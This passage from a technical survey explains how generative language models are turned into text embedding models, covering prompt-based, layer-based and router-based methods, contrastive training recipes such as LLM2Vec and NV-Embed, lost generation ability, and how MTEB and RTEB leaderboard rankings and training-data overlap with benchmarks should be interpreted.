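A prompt can also change what the last hidden state predicts. Jiang and colleagues' method, PromptEOL, wraps the text in a template such as *This sentence: "A jockey riding a horse." means in one word: "* and takes the hidden state at the final quotation mark as the embedding. The next token should be a word that sums up the sentence, so predicting it and representing the meaning become nearly the same task. "The train is late." and "Le train est en retard." are normally followed by different words, but inside the template both might be followed by "delay".

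The words "in one word" are essential. Jiang and colleagues started from an older template for BERT, in which a masked token and a full stop follow the word "means". The full stop leaves room for only one word, and when they deleted it, the correlation between BERT's similarity scores and human ratings on one dataset fell from 73.4 to 33.9. A decoder can't use a full stop that comes after the gap, so its template has to state the limit beforehand. For the jockey sentence, the vocabulary vector closest to the hidden state was that of "Equestrian" with the limit and that of an uninformative word such as "The" without it.

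The next table shows average correlations on the seven similarity datasets for four of the OPT models. In the last column, the prompt also contains one worked example, a sentence with its one-word summary.

| OPT model | Mean of hidden states | PromptEOL | PromptEOL with an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 50.9 | 67.0 | 67.5 |
| 1.3B | 52.2 | 73.2 | 77.5 |
| 6.7B | 51.0 | 72.1 | 79.1 |
| 66B | 49.4 | 68.8 | 78.2 |

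With an example in its prompt, the 1.3-billion-parameter model beats unsupervised SimCSE, a contrastively trained BERT that scores 76.3. The comparison slightly favors PromptEOL, because Jiang and colleagues tried 300 examples on each model and kept the one that gave the best agreement with human ratings on a development set. Still, they changed no weights, and using a different prompt raised the score by 16 points or more at every model size in the table.

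On the MTEB subset, Springer and colleagues found that PromptEOL with Mistral 7B matched echo embeddings, scoring 55.0 without doubling the length of the input. It was better at recognising duplicates and paraphrases but worse at retrieval (19.1 against 23.6), and it was more sensitive to small changes in the wording of the prompt.

Later work has mostly varied the prompt. *Simple Techniques for Enhancing Sentence Embeddings in Generative Language Models* (2024) puts "After thinking step by step" before the template, although the model writes out no steps. *Meta-Task Prompting Elicits Embeddings from Large Language Models* (2024) uses one-word prompts for several tasks. *ReverseEOL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of causal attention by embedding the text both forwards and in reverse, then combining the two vectors. In the reversed text the opening words come last, so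 their hidden states can draw on everything that originally followed them. This improved existing training-free methods on a broad range of models.

The two sentences about the train may still end up far apart. *Steering beyond Language* (2026) reports that training-free embeddings group texts by language even when their meaning is the same. The paper's method removes the directions associated with language from the model's activations while the model runs. Texts with the same meaning then lie closer together across languages, and the embeddings distinguish meanings better within each language.

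### Reading an earlier layer

The last layer feeds the prediction of the next token, so an earlier layer may represent the text more generally. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) took embeddings from every layer of several models, including BERT and the decoders Pythia and Llama 3, and tested them on 32 MTEB tasks. In nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. Choosing the best of many layers after seeing their scores exaggerates the advantage somewhat, but intermediate layers also had higher average scores than the last one across all 32 tasks. The tasks covered classification, clustering and reranking, so the results don't show whether middle layers are better for searching a whole collection.

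To explain the pattern, they measured how widely a text's token vectors spread out at each layer. Stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix $Z$, and let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $ZZ^{\top}$. The entropy is

$$S=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j}$$

$S$ is 0.69 if the vectors spread equally along two directions, and 0.06 if 99% of the total lies along one of them. In Pythia the entropy drops sharply in the middle layers, which Skean and colleagues interpret as the model filtering out detail. This can't fully explain why intermediate layers beat the last one, because BERT's do too, even though its entropy stays high throughout. The evidence for a link with next-item prediction was clearer in image models. A model trained to predict the next patch of an image also did best in its middle layers, while four trained in other ways improved up to the last layer.

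Researchers have not settled which layers give the best embeddings. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) builds embeddings from the value vectors inside attention, which it finds encode sentence meaning better than hidden states do. For Llama 2 7B it uses layers 20 to 27 of 32, well past the middle. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) introduces a way to select layers for a given task that outperformed both the last layer and the measures Skean and colleagues proposed. Using a single layer may be too restrictive. *Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry* (2026) trained a small network to combine all the layers, without changing the language model's weights, and it substantially outperformed the best single layer.

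### Using a router's choices

Mixture-of-experts language models compute another vector that can serve as an embedding. In these models, a layer contains many feed-forward networks, known as experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token by computing a weight for every expert. The weights sum to one. In *Your Mixture-of-Experts LLM Is Secretly an Embedding Model For Free*, Li and Zhou (2024) joined the last token's router weights from every layer into one vector. For DeepSeekMoE-16B, which has 28 layers of 64 experts, this vector contains 1,792 numbers.

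They also combined router weights with the usual embedding, the last token's final hidden state. For each pair of texts they added the two cosine similarities:

$$\text{sim}=\cos_{\text{hidden}}+\alpha\,\cos_{\text{router}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the influence of the router. The table gives averages over six MTEB task types, without retrieval, for texts in the PromptEOL template.

| Model | Hidden state | Router weights | Both |
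|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 42.3 | 44.0 | 53.3 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 51.7 | 42.1 | 55.0 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 53.7 | 42.4 | 55.2 |

Router weights alone beat the hidden state in only one of the three models, and there the hidden state was unusually poor. Combining the two was best in all three, though for OLMoE it added only 1.5 points. In an analysis of similarity ratings on DeepSeekMoE, for most sentence pairs where at least one of the two vectors failed, the other succeeded. Since a router computes its weights from the hidden states in its own layer, anything it contributes must already be in those states and either be lost by the final hidden state or be missed by cosine similarity.

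*Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) counts how often each expert is active over all the tokens of a prompt, instead of using the last token's weights. With 16 layers of 64 experts, this gives a "fingerprint" of 1,024 numbers for comparing prompts.

### Missing information or poor arrangement

A low score can mean that an embedding lacks the information a task needs, or that it has the information in a form that cosine similarity can't use. Other tests can help distinguish the two causes.

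The most direct way to test what information the frozen vectors contain is to train a probe on them. Jiang and colleagues' averaged OPT states get similarity scores near 50 at every model size, but when a logistic regression is trained on them, its average accuracy on seven classification datasets rises from 85.6% for the smallest model to 90.1% for the largest. The larger models' vectors therefore contain more usable information, even though their cosine similarity scores are no better. These classification tasks are fairly coarse, however, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones. A vector could contain enough information for all of them and still lack the details needed to match a question with its answer.

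Removing directions from a vector can't add information to it. So when doing this improves cosine similarities, as in *Steering beyond Language*, the vector probably already contained the information, but arranged in a way that made the similarities less accurate.

The effect of a prompt is harder to interpret because the prompt changes the computation. PromptEOL's gains show that the model's weights could already produce a better sentence representation, but not that the unprompted hidden states contained it. If a middle layer gives better embeddings than the last one, the later layers may have lost information or only rearranged it, and probing both layers would help to tell which. These methods can be combined. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) keeps its language model frozen and varies the prompt, the layer and the small network that processes the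 result.

It is still unclear whether the models' original hidden states contain the information needed for retrieval. None of these models scored above 27 on retrieval with repetition or one-word prompts, and probes for sentiment or topic don't test for that information. The large gains from LLM2Vec's short training suggest that much of it was already present, but the training changes the weights, so the gains can't prove this.

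## Training a language model to embed: how little is needed and what is lost

Repetition and one-word prompts left the frozen models' retrieval scores below 27. Contrastive training produces much higher scores, and it can be short. This supports the transfer claim, because a decoder that embeds well after a few hours of training must have learned most of what it needed in pretraining. But an ordinary embedding model made this way can no longer generate text.

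### Four recipes

OpenAI trained the first large decoders for embedding in *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training* (Neelakantan, Xu and colleagues, 2022). It started from GPT models with 300 million to 175 billion parameters and trained all the weights on a contrastive loss. The training needed no labels because it treated neighbouring pieces of text from the internet as matching pairs. On Natural Questions, which requires a search through 21 million Wikipedia documents, the largest model's top-20 recall was 78.8, compared with 62.9 for BM25 and 67.2 for Contriever, an encoder also trained without labels. On sentence similarity, the largest model scored 71.1, below unsupervised SimCSE's 79.8.

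*SGPT* (Muennighoff, 2022) trained far less of the network. It froze all of GPT-J except the 692,000 bias terms, constants that some layers add to their outputs, which make up 0.012% of the model. The training data were queries and passages from MS MARCO. The trained model was tested on BEIR, the collection of search datasets from which MTEB takes its retrieval tasks, and averaged 49.0, compared with 42.8 for BM25. On the 11 BEIR datasets that OpenAI had used, it scored 55.0, compared with 52.8 for OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. On the original MTEB, training raised GPT-J's average from 45.2 to 58.9 and its retrieval score from 19.8 to 50.3.

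In *Improving Text Embeddings with Large Language Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to generate much of the training data for E5-Mistral. They prompted the models to brainstorm tasks, then to write examples for each one. A typical example has a query, a matching document and a hard negative, which is a document that looks relevant but isn't. This gave them 500,000 examples in 93 languages. They then trained Mistral 7B for fewer than 1,000 steps with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. The model scored 63.1 on MTEB with synthetic data alone and 66.6 with 13 public datasets added. The public data helped most with retrieval, where the score rose from 46.9 to 56.9.

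Lee, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *NV-Embed*, removed Mistral 7B's causal mask during contrastive training and added a small trainable attention layer before taking the mean. They trained first on retrieval data, then on a mixture that included classification, clustering and similarity. The second version of NV-Embed scored 72.3, 5.7 points above E5-Mistral. Nearly three-quarters of that lead comes from classification and clustering. For those tasks, Lee and colleagues used the training portions of many MTEB classification datasets and text from the same sources as its clustering datasets. They removed clustering examples that matched the test data, but the lead still partly reflects closer preparation for the benchmark. Removing the mask contributed little, since the same model with causal attention scored 71.6.

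### LLM2Vec: under five hours without labelled text

These recipes, apart from OpenAI's, depend on labelled or synthetic pairs, which could teach a model a good deal about what counts as relevant. LLM2Vec uses neither. BehnamGhader and colleagues adapted four decoders in three steps:

1. Remove the causal mask, so that every token can draw on the whole text.
2. Train the model on masked next-token prediction. This hides some of the tokens in a passage, and the model predicts them from the text on both sides. The prediction for position $i$ comes from the hidden state at position $i-1$, as it did in pretraining.
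3. Train it with unsupervised SimCSE. Each sentence goes through the model twice with different dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's internal values. The two slightly different embeddings form a matching pair, and the other sentences in the batch are the negatives.

The second step uses 1,000 batches of 32 passages and takes 100 minutes on a single A100 GPU for the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The third uses 1,000 batches of 128 sentences and takes three hours. Both use LoRA and text from Wikipedia. BehnamGhader and colleagues chose Wikipedia because the models had presumably seen it in pretraining, so the extra training should teach them little besides how to use later tokens and how to represent a whole text. Human labels played a small part in choosing the settings. The team hid 20% of the tokens for the Llama models and 80% for Mistral because those shares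 gave the best results on SICK-R, a similarity dataset in MTEB.

The table shows averages on the original English MTEB. S-LLaMA is a cut-down version of Llama 2. For models whose mask is removed without any training, BehnamGhader and colleagues report full-benchmark scores in only two cases.

| Model | Causal attention | Mask removed, no training | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
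| S-LLaMA 1.3B | 35.1 | – | 41.4 | 49.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 44.5 | – | 45.7 | 55.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.5 | 46.9 | 49.4 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.0 | 30.6 | 48.8 | 56.2 |

Removing the mask without further training lowers Llama 3's retrieval score from 15.2 to 3.9, as one would expect of a model that never learned to use later tokens. Mistral, surprisingly, improves. To find out why, BehnamGhader and colleagues ran the same Wikipedia paragraph through each model with and without the mask and compared the hidden states. The two sets of states differed in almost every layer of the Llama models but were nearly the same in Mistral.

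LLM2Vec speculates that Mistral's pretraining included some bidirectional attention, perhaps through prefix language modelling, in which a model reads the start of a text bidirectionally and predicts the rest. Other versions of Mistral 7B behave in the same way, but the explanation is still a guess based on the model's behaviour. If it is right, Mistral is a poor test of what purely causal pretraining can do. The same problem would apply to E5-Mistral, NV-Embed and GritLM, which are all built on Mistral. Llama 3's final score of 56.2 is therefore better evidence for the transfer claim than Mistral's 56.8.

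A second set of experiments shows how much each step contributes. The scores below are for a 15-task subset of MTEB, and each uses the best of three pooling rules.

| Adaptation | S-LLaMA 1.3B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0 | 47.9 | 44.0 |
| SimCSE with causal attention | 47.1 | 53.6 | 54.0 |
| Mask removed, then SimCSE | 44.8 | 44.1 | 60.3 |
| Mask removed, then masked next-token prediction | 42.1 | 48.0 | 53.9 |
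| All three steps | 52.4 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Llama 2 scores 15 points lower without masked next-token prediction, but Mistral scores almost the same. In all three models, SimCSE with the causal mask in place gives at least half of the total gain. A decoder can therefore become a much better encoder without attending to later tokens.

The mask matters even less when labelled data is plentiful. When BehnamGhader and colleagues trained the models on about 1.5 million public labelled examples, Mistral scored 63.2 with causal attention and 64.8 after the first two LLM2Vec steps, while Llama 3 scored 63.9 and 65.0. SimCSE no longer improved either model's final score. The three models tracked during this training, S-LLaMA, Llama 2 and Mistral, reached better scores in fewer training steps if they had first gone through LLM2Vec. *Scaling Sparse and Dense Retrieval in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2025) also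 used only the first two LLM2Vec steps to prepare its decoders for retrieval training, running them on MS MARCO instead of Wikipedia.

### From a small adaptation to a latent ability

Two thousand training steps, with no labelled pairs and on text the models had probably already seen, raised Mistral's retrieval score from 10.4 to 38.1 and Llama 3's from 15.2 to 39.2. Such training can't teach a model much about language or the world, so most of the knowledge behind the new scores must have come from pretraining. This supports the view that the ability to embed was already latent in the models.

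The pattern of the gains supports this. Mistral's similarity score, which depends on raw cosines, rose from 58.6 to 78.5, while its classification score rose from 71.1 to 74.1. If the adaptation had mainly added information, classification should have gained more, though classification needs only fairly coarse information.

Tests on single words support the same conclusion. BehnamGhader and colleagues trained linear classifiers on frozen hidden states to label parts of speech. Llama 2 7B, with its causal mask and no adaptation, scored 91.5, while DeBERTa-v3-large, a strong encoder, scored 86.5. Training Llama with masked next-token prediction raised its score by only about one point. Llama is much larger and was pretrained on more text, so this is not a fair comparison of decoders and encoders, but the result shows that Llama's hidden states already held a lot of information about individual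 words before any embedding training.

Wang and colleagues tested whether models benefit from more contrastive training than E5-Mistral received. Developers of encoder-based embedding models often train them first on huge numbers of loosely matched text pairs, then fine-tune them on better ones. That first round raised the retrieval score of XLM-R large, a masked encoder, by 8.2 points but made almost no difference to Mistral 7B. Wang and colleagues conclude that extensive next-token pretraining had already given Mistral good representations, and they call generation and embedding "two sides of the same coin". However, Mistral also has many more parameters than XLM-R, so the comparison can't separate the effect of next-token prediction from that of scale.

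Pretraining seems to be necessary. Neelakantan and colleagues report that they started from GPT models because the contrastive signal alone was not enough to learn useful representations. But the pretraining need not be generative. SimCSE also raises BERT's MTEB average, from 38.3 to 45.5, using only unlabelled sentences. The small amount of adaptation needed therefore supports the idea that pretrained decoders already hold much of what an encoder needs, but not that models learn more from predicting the next token than from filling in masked ones.

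A short adaptation also doesn't provide everything a search engine needs. LLM2Vec's retrieval score with Mistral is 19 points below E5-Mistral's, and much of that difference probably comes from E5-Mistral's 1.8 million training examples. Some of those examples teach conventions, such as whether a search for a claim should return documents that support it or refute it. Others may teach distinctions that the model didn't have before, but the benchmark scores don't separate these two effects.

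### Old space or new space

The main objection to this argument is that contrastive training may build a new representation and use the pretrained network only as a good starting point. *ShiftRAG* (2026) takes a similar view. It plots document embeddings from a question-answering dataset before and after training, with causal and with bidirectional attention. After training, the two kinds of attention produce clearly separate clusters, and the paper concludes that the retrieval space is "fundamentally different" from the generation space.

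The plots are weak evidence for that conclusion. They use t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional vectors as points on a flat map and is designed to keep near neighbours together. If one set of embeddings were a copy of the other with the same vector added to each, the map could show two separate clusters even though the distances between texts were identical in both sets.

Nie, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *A Text is Worth Several Tokens*, looked for a more specific link between the two spaces. They took text embeddings from eight embedders, including SGPT, LLM2Vec and GritLM, and passed them through the language modelling head of the generator each embedder was built from. The highest-scoring tokens were closely related to the text, whereas they would be expected to be arbitrary if training had built an unrelated space. For the question "What diseases are parrots prone to?", they included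 "disease", "birds" and "suscept". Embeddings from the generators before embedding training also gave high scores to some words from the text, but most of their top tokens were uninformative, such as "and" and "the".

The tokens also change with the task. Nie and colleagues gave LLM2Vec three sentences:

- "I really enjoyed the movie last night."
- "I didn't enjoy the movie last night at all."
- "I had a great time watching the film this afternoon."

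Without an instruction, the top tokens were mostly words like "movie" and "cinema", and the first sentence was closer to the second (cosine similarity 0.82) than to the third (0.72). With an instruction to classify the emotion, the top tokens became words like "joy" for the first and third sentences and words like "sad" for the second. The first sentence was now slightly closer to the third (0.83) than to the second (0.81).

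This link to the vocabulary is strong enough to use for search. Nie and colleagues replaced each document's embedding with scores for its top 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, then matched these against the query's words and top tokens. This kept about 80% of the original retrieval performance. They did not find the same link in several smaller encoders, including SimCSE and Contriever.

To find out what training changes, they compared embeddings of 10,000 Wikipedia texts before and after it. They first computed the principal components of the untrained embeddings, which are the directions that account for most of their content, in descending order. They then measured the average movement along each one:

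$$v_j=\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{h}-h)\cdot u_j\big]$$

where $h$ is a text's embedding before training, $\hat{h}$ its embedding afterwards, and $u_j$ the $j$-th component. The movement along the first component was by far the largest. In most of the contrastively trained models it was a decrease, though in GritLM it was a small increase, which Nie and colleagues put down to its training on both tasks. The first component mainly raises the scores of uninformative tokens. When they subtracted a suitable amount of it from untrained embeddings, more meaningful tokens came to the top without any training. They infer that the original embeddings were already aligned with the key words of a text, but that this one component hid it.

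Training must do more than this. Because $v_j$ is an average over texts, movements in opposite directions cancel out, and those are the movements that separate one text from another. If training pushed half of the texts one unit up along some component and the other half one unit down, $v_j$ would be zero, although the similarities between texts could change a great deal. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting the first component alone doesn't give embeddings as good as those from contrastive training. The old vocabulary vectors still fit the trained embeddings, which is evidence against a wholly new space, but training could still rearrange the space much more than a single shift would.

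### What happens to the ability to write

The contrastive loss depends only on the similarities between a model's embeddings, so it does nothing to preserve next-token prediction. Developers normally discard the language modelling head before training. In the GRIT paper, Muennighoff and colleagues put the head back on SGPT, which had been trained from GPT-J, and tested it on six generative benchmarks. SGPT averaged 8.0, compared with 13.3 for GPT-J. SGPT scored zero on programming and on a set of hard reasoning tasks, and 24.4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25. GPT-J was a weak generator to begin with, so its average could not fall far. Mistral 7B was a stronger generator, and its average fell from 41.1 to 7.6 after the embedding-only training that GRIT used as a control.

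The small number of weights changed in SGPT is weak evidence that the model still works in much the same way. Although 99.99% of its weights stayed the same, the few trained biases affect every token the model processes, and changing them was enough to ruin its writing. The argument from small adaptation is stronger when it rests on how little the training data could have taught the model, as in LLM2Vec.

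The key-token results suggest one reason for the damage. An embedding model's hidden states may still indicate relevant words, but generating text requires predicting the next word. A model that responds to "What diseases are parrots prone to?" by repeating "disease" and "birds" has identified the topic but can't answer the question.

The knowledge needed for writing is not gone, however, because a developer can undo the change exactly. LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

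$$W'=W+BA$$

where $W$ stays frozen and training changes only the two thin matrices $B$ and $A$. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and the rank of 16 used for E5-Mistral and LLM2Vec, $B$ and $A$ together contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in $W$. If the software leaves out $BA$ and restores the causal mask, it has the original generator again, with no loss at all. LLM2Vec merges the correction from its second step into the base weights before starting the third, so a developer who wants to switch back must also keep that correction or the original weights. SGPT's biases work in the same way. Muennighoff notes that a server already running the 22.5-gigabyte GPT-J needs only another 22 megabytes to offer SGPT as well.

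Switchable adapters therefore solve the storage problem, but they don't establish the coexistence claim, which requires one set of weights to do both tasks. The model needs the adapter on to embed well and off to generate text. The two settings also compute different hidden states for the same text, so a system that finds a document with the adapter on has to process it again with the adapter off before using it in an answer.

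## What rankings of current embedding models show

Most of the top embedding models in 2026 started out as text generators. This is good evidence that a text generator can be turned into an excellent embedding model, but weaker evidence that generative pretraining explains the high rankings, because these models differ from lower-ranked ones in many other ways.

### The leading models

The multilingual version of MTEB has 131 tasks of nine types and covers more than 250 languages. Harrier, an open-weight model family from Microsoft, ranked first on 6 April 2026. KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B was second and NVIDIA's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B third, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Bing team open-sources "Harrier" embedding model*. Google's Gemini Embedding 2 ranked below Harrier, according to Neowin's *Microsoft's new Harrier models top benchmarks, outperforming Google's Gemini Embedding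 2*.

The table gives average scores on this benchmark. The Harrier scores come from Microsoft, and the two Bekko scores come from *Bekko Embedding* (2026). The rest come from the October 2025 leaderboard, as reproduced in *Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B* (Babakhin, Osmulski and colleagues, 2025).

| Model | Backbone | Parameters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrier 27B | Gemma 3 | 27B | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Qwen3 | 8B | 70.6 |
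| Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B | Llama 3.1 | 7.5B | 69.5 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | Qwen3 | 4B | 69.5 |
| gemini-embedding-001 | Gemini | not published | 68.4 |
| Harrier 270M | Gemma 3 | 0.27B | 66.5 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | Qwen3 | 0.6B | 64.3 |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | XLM-R (masked encoder) | 0.56B | 63.2 |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | Qwen2 | 7B | 62.5 |
| Linq-Embed-Mistral | Mistral | 7B | 61.5 |
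| bekko-a25m | mmBERT (masked encoder) | 0.12B | 58.3 |
| bekko-a8m | mmBERT (masked encoder) | 0.11B | 56.7 |

Nine of the top ten models in October 2025 came from generative language models; the exception was multilingual-e5-large-instruct, in eighth place. The top three in April 2026 all have generative backbones. Harrier's largest and smallest versions use Gemma 3 as their backbone, according to majentik's *harrier-oss-v1-27b-MLX-8bit* and *harrier embedding oss 270m*.

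The leaderboard officially ranks models by Borda count rather than average score. On each task, a model gets more votes the more rivals it beats, regardless of the margin. In October 2025, Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B came first with 39,573 votes, about half a percent more than gemini-embedding-001. Qwen3-Embedding-8B came third, although it had the highest average. Babakhin and colleagues, who developed Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, argue that very high scores on a few tasks can inflate an average. But Qwen3-Embedding-8B beat their model in five of the nine task types, including retrieval and similarity, so which model is better depends on the ranking rule.

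RTEB, the Retrieval Embedding Benchmark, tests only search, mostly in law, finance, programming and healthcare. Nemotron 3 Embed 8B, which NVIDIA (2026) released in July, scores 78.5 on 16 of RTEB's public tasks. *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* (Oldridge, 2026) reports that the Nemotron family had the best results on RTEB as of 30 November. NVIDIA started from Ministral-3-8B-Instruct, a generative model, and trained the 8B model on more than 50 million examples.

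The leading developers don't all handle attention and pooling the same way. NVIDIA's Llama-Embed-Nemotron and Nemotron 3 Embed use bidirectional attention and average the hidden states. Harrier uses the last token's hidden state, which is the usual choice for a model with causal attention.

### From Llama 3.1 to an embedding model

Babakhin and colleagues describe in detail how NVIDIA built Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. They started with Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens, and proceeded as follows:

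1. They removed the causal mask from every layer and made all the weights trainable.
2. They trained the model on 11.8 million pairs of questions and web passages, with one hard negative per question. This stage taught it both to use later tokens and to embed, without the masked-token step of LLM2Vec.
3. They fine-tuned it on 4.3 million examples of retrieval, classification, similarity and matching translations, with four hard negatives each. For classification, the matching "document" is the name of the correct label, and the negatives are names of wrong labels.
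4. They repeated the training with different data mixes and settings, and averaged the weights of six of the resulting models.

They used two existing embedding models, E5-Mistral and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, to find the hard negatives. A passage that looks very similar to a question may answer it, so they rejected any candidate whose similarity to the question was at least 95% of the correct passage's. If the correct passage has a similarity of 0.80, for example, the limit is 0.76.

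The team ran most of its experiments on a smaller model, trained from Llama 3.2 1B on the fine-tuning data alone. One experiment compared four versions of the contrastive loss. The version with only hard negatives averaged 64.0 on multilingual MTEB, while the version Google used for Gemini Embedding, which also treats the other passages in the batch as negatives, averaged 63.8. In-batch negatives therefore seem to add little when the hard negatives are good.

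Another experiment added 100,000 synthetic classification examples. When a single language model wrote them all, the average score rose from 62.0 to between 62.2 and 62.6, depending on the model. Examples from the largest of the six models tested, with 400 billion parameters, helped less than those from a model with 21 billion. Mixing examples from all six gave the highest score, 62.9. Averaging the weights of the full-size models produced a similar gain, from 68.6 for the best single model to 69.5.

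None of these experiments varied the type of pretraining or the attention mask, so they show how to adapt Llama but not whether a masked encoder of the same size would have done as well.

### Can the leading models still generate?

The leading embedding models have probably lost most of their ability to write. NVIDIA trained Llama-Embed-Nemotron only on a contrastive loss, as in the GRIT control that ruined Mistral 7B's ability to generate text. NVIDIA's published tests of both Nemotron models cover only embedding tasks. Because the training changed all of Llama's weights, with no small adapter to switch off, a developer who also wants to generate text has to load the original Llama 3.1 as a second model.

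Major providers still offer separate models for embedding and generation. Cohere's *Embed 5*, released in September 2026, is a separate product from the company's generative Command models. *The Commercial Tax* (2026) tested dedicated embedding models from OpenAI and Google. *OpenEmbed* (Xie, 2026) lists Google, Amazon and ByteDance among the companies that sell access to models for embedding both images and text, and Alibaba, Tencent and NVIDIA among those that release the weights of such models.

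This is only weak evidence against the coexistence claim, because there are practical reasons to keep the models separate. An embedding model can be much smaller than a good generator, and a search system may need to run it on millions of documents. Stored embeddings work only with queries embedded in the same space, so changing the model usually means embedding the whole collection again. Cohere avoids this by giving the Pro and Fast versions of Embed 5 a shared embedding space. NVIDIA designed Nemotron 3.5 Embed to add support for document images while keeping the text embeddings of Nemotron 3 Embed. If a provider used one model for both jobs, each improvement to the generator could make customers' stored embeddings useless.

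### What small encoders offer

Small encoders remain popular because the best embedding models take a lot of computation to run. *Bekko Embedding* points out that a coding agent's language model usually runs on a remote server, while its search may run on a local machine without a GPU. That machine has to embed every new document and every query.

The two Bekko models are cut-down versions of mmBERT-small. The smaller one, bekko-a8m, has 106 million parameters, but most of them are in a vocabulary table where the model only looks up entries. It computes with 7.7 million parameters per token, and NVIDIA's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B with about 7 billion, so bekko-a8m needs very roughly a nine-hundredth of the computation. On the retrieval tasks of multilingual MTEB, bekko-a8m scores 56.2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B scores 68.7.

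Its embeddings are also shorter, with 384 numbers instead of 4,096. At four bytes per number, a million embeddings take up 1.5 gigabytes instead of 16.

bekko-a8m is much faster even than other encoders. On a desktop processor, it embeds 100,000 documents in about 5 minutes, while multilingual-e5-large takes about 80. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, it embeds 10,000 documents in 5 minutes, while the larger encoder takes about two hours.

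Some small models are good at retrieval but weak at other tasks. The encoder granite-embedding-97m-r2 scores 60.3 on the multilingual retrieval tasks, more than either Bekko model, but 51.9 on the full benchmark, where both Bekko models beat it. Small models with generative backbones also do well. Harrier 270M and Google's EmbeddingGemma 300M both beat the larger Bekko model on retrieval and on the full benchmark, though they need at least four times as much computation per token.

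### Training on the benchmark's own datasets

A model can also rise in the rankings because its developers trained it on data from the benchmark. Babakhin and colleagues measured how much this can help. They chose five classification datasets from multilingual MTEB and trained the 1B model in three ways:

| Added training data | Product reviews (Amazon) | Greek legal texts | Tweet topics | Average of all five |
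|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | 38.2 | 72.9 | 57.5 |
| 1 million synthetic classification examples | 82.6 | 42.6 | 78.0 | 63.8 |
| 75,000 examples from the five datasets' training portions | 90.5 | 60.5 | 80.1 | 72.0 |

For tweet topics, the third model had only 1,500 examples from the dataset itself, yet it beat the model with a million synthetic ones. Training on texts and labels of the same kind as the test's is enough to produce these results, even without a leak of the test questions.

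NVIDIA used the third model only for this experiment and removed most MTEB data from the training of Llama-Embed-Nemotron, which has a zero-shot score of 99%, compared with 78% for Harrier 27B and 73% for KaLM. In the table, real examples have an 8-point advantage over synthetic ones. As a rough estimate, if Harrier gained that much on the 22% of tasks that aren't zero-shot for it, its average would rise by 1.8 points, less than its 4.8-point lead over Llama-Embed-Nemotron. The true effect could be larger or smaller, since the experiment covered only classification and a much smaller model.

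Zero-shot scores can also miss some exposure to benchmark data, because they depend on what developers disclose and don't account for what a model learns indirectly from another embedding model. For example, Microsoft trained the two smaller Harriers partly to imitate larger embedding models, so the smaller models may have picked up some of what the larger ones learned from benchmark data.

One way to check for overfitting is to compare scores on familiar datasets with scores on harder versions of them, as *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) does. On the original Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions sorted by intent, four of the models scored between 90.9 and 92.4. On the harder version they scored between 79.6 and 87.6, and the lowest-scoring of the four rose to second. On a similarity dataset, the same models lost at most 2.5 points. These drops don't prove contamination,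 because a model can do worse on harder texts without having trained on the originals, but they show that models with nearly equal scores on a benchmark can score very differently on a harder version of it.

RTEB combines public datasets with private ones that only the benchmark's maintainers can access. Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* (2025) reported that some models did notably worse on the private sets, which suggests overfitting to the public ones. According to MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual*, the maintainers have temporarily removed the private results, so the leaderboard no longer allows this comparison. The MTEB software now ranks models on RTEB's public tasks alone.

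Nemotron 3 Embed's lead is harder to interpret because NVIDIA lists FinQA, JaQuAD, MIRACL and APPS among its training data, and all four are also public RTEB datasets. If NVIDIA used only their training portions, the model was not trained on the test questions themselves, but it was trained on similar ones. The private results might have the same problem, because one private set comes from TAT-QA, a public dataset that NVIDIA also used in training.

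### Why rankings can't isolate the effect of pretraining

Several differences could explain why Harrier 27B beats Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. Harrier has 3.6 times as many parameters and a different backbone. Microsoft trained it on more than 2 billion examples, plus synthetic data from GPT-5, while NVIDIA used 16 million pairs. Harrier has also had more exposure to the benchmark's datasets. The leaderboard can't show how much each difference contributed.

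Size alone is a poor guide to an embedding model's score. Harrier 270M outscores gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct by 4 points with about a twenty-fifth of the parameters. On RTEB, NVIDIA's 1-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Embed scores 72.4, while an earlier NVIDIA model of about the same size scores 62.0. Going from 1 to 8 billion parameters adds another 6 points, less than the 10.4-point gain between the two smaller models. Larger models may account for part of the 10.4 points, because NVIDIA makes its compact models by pruning and distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one.

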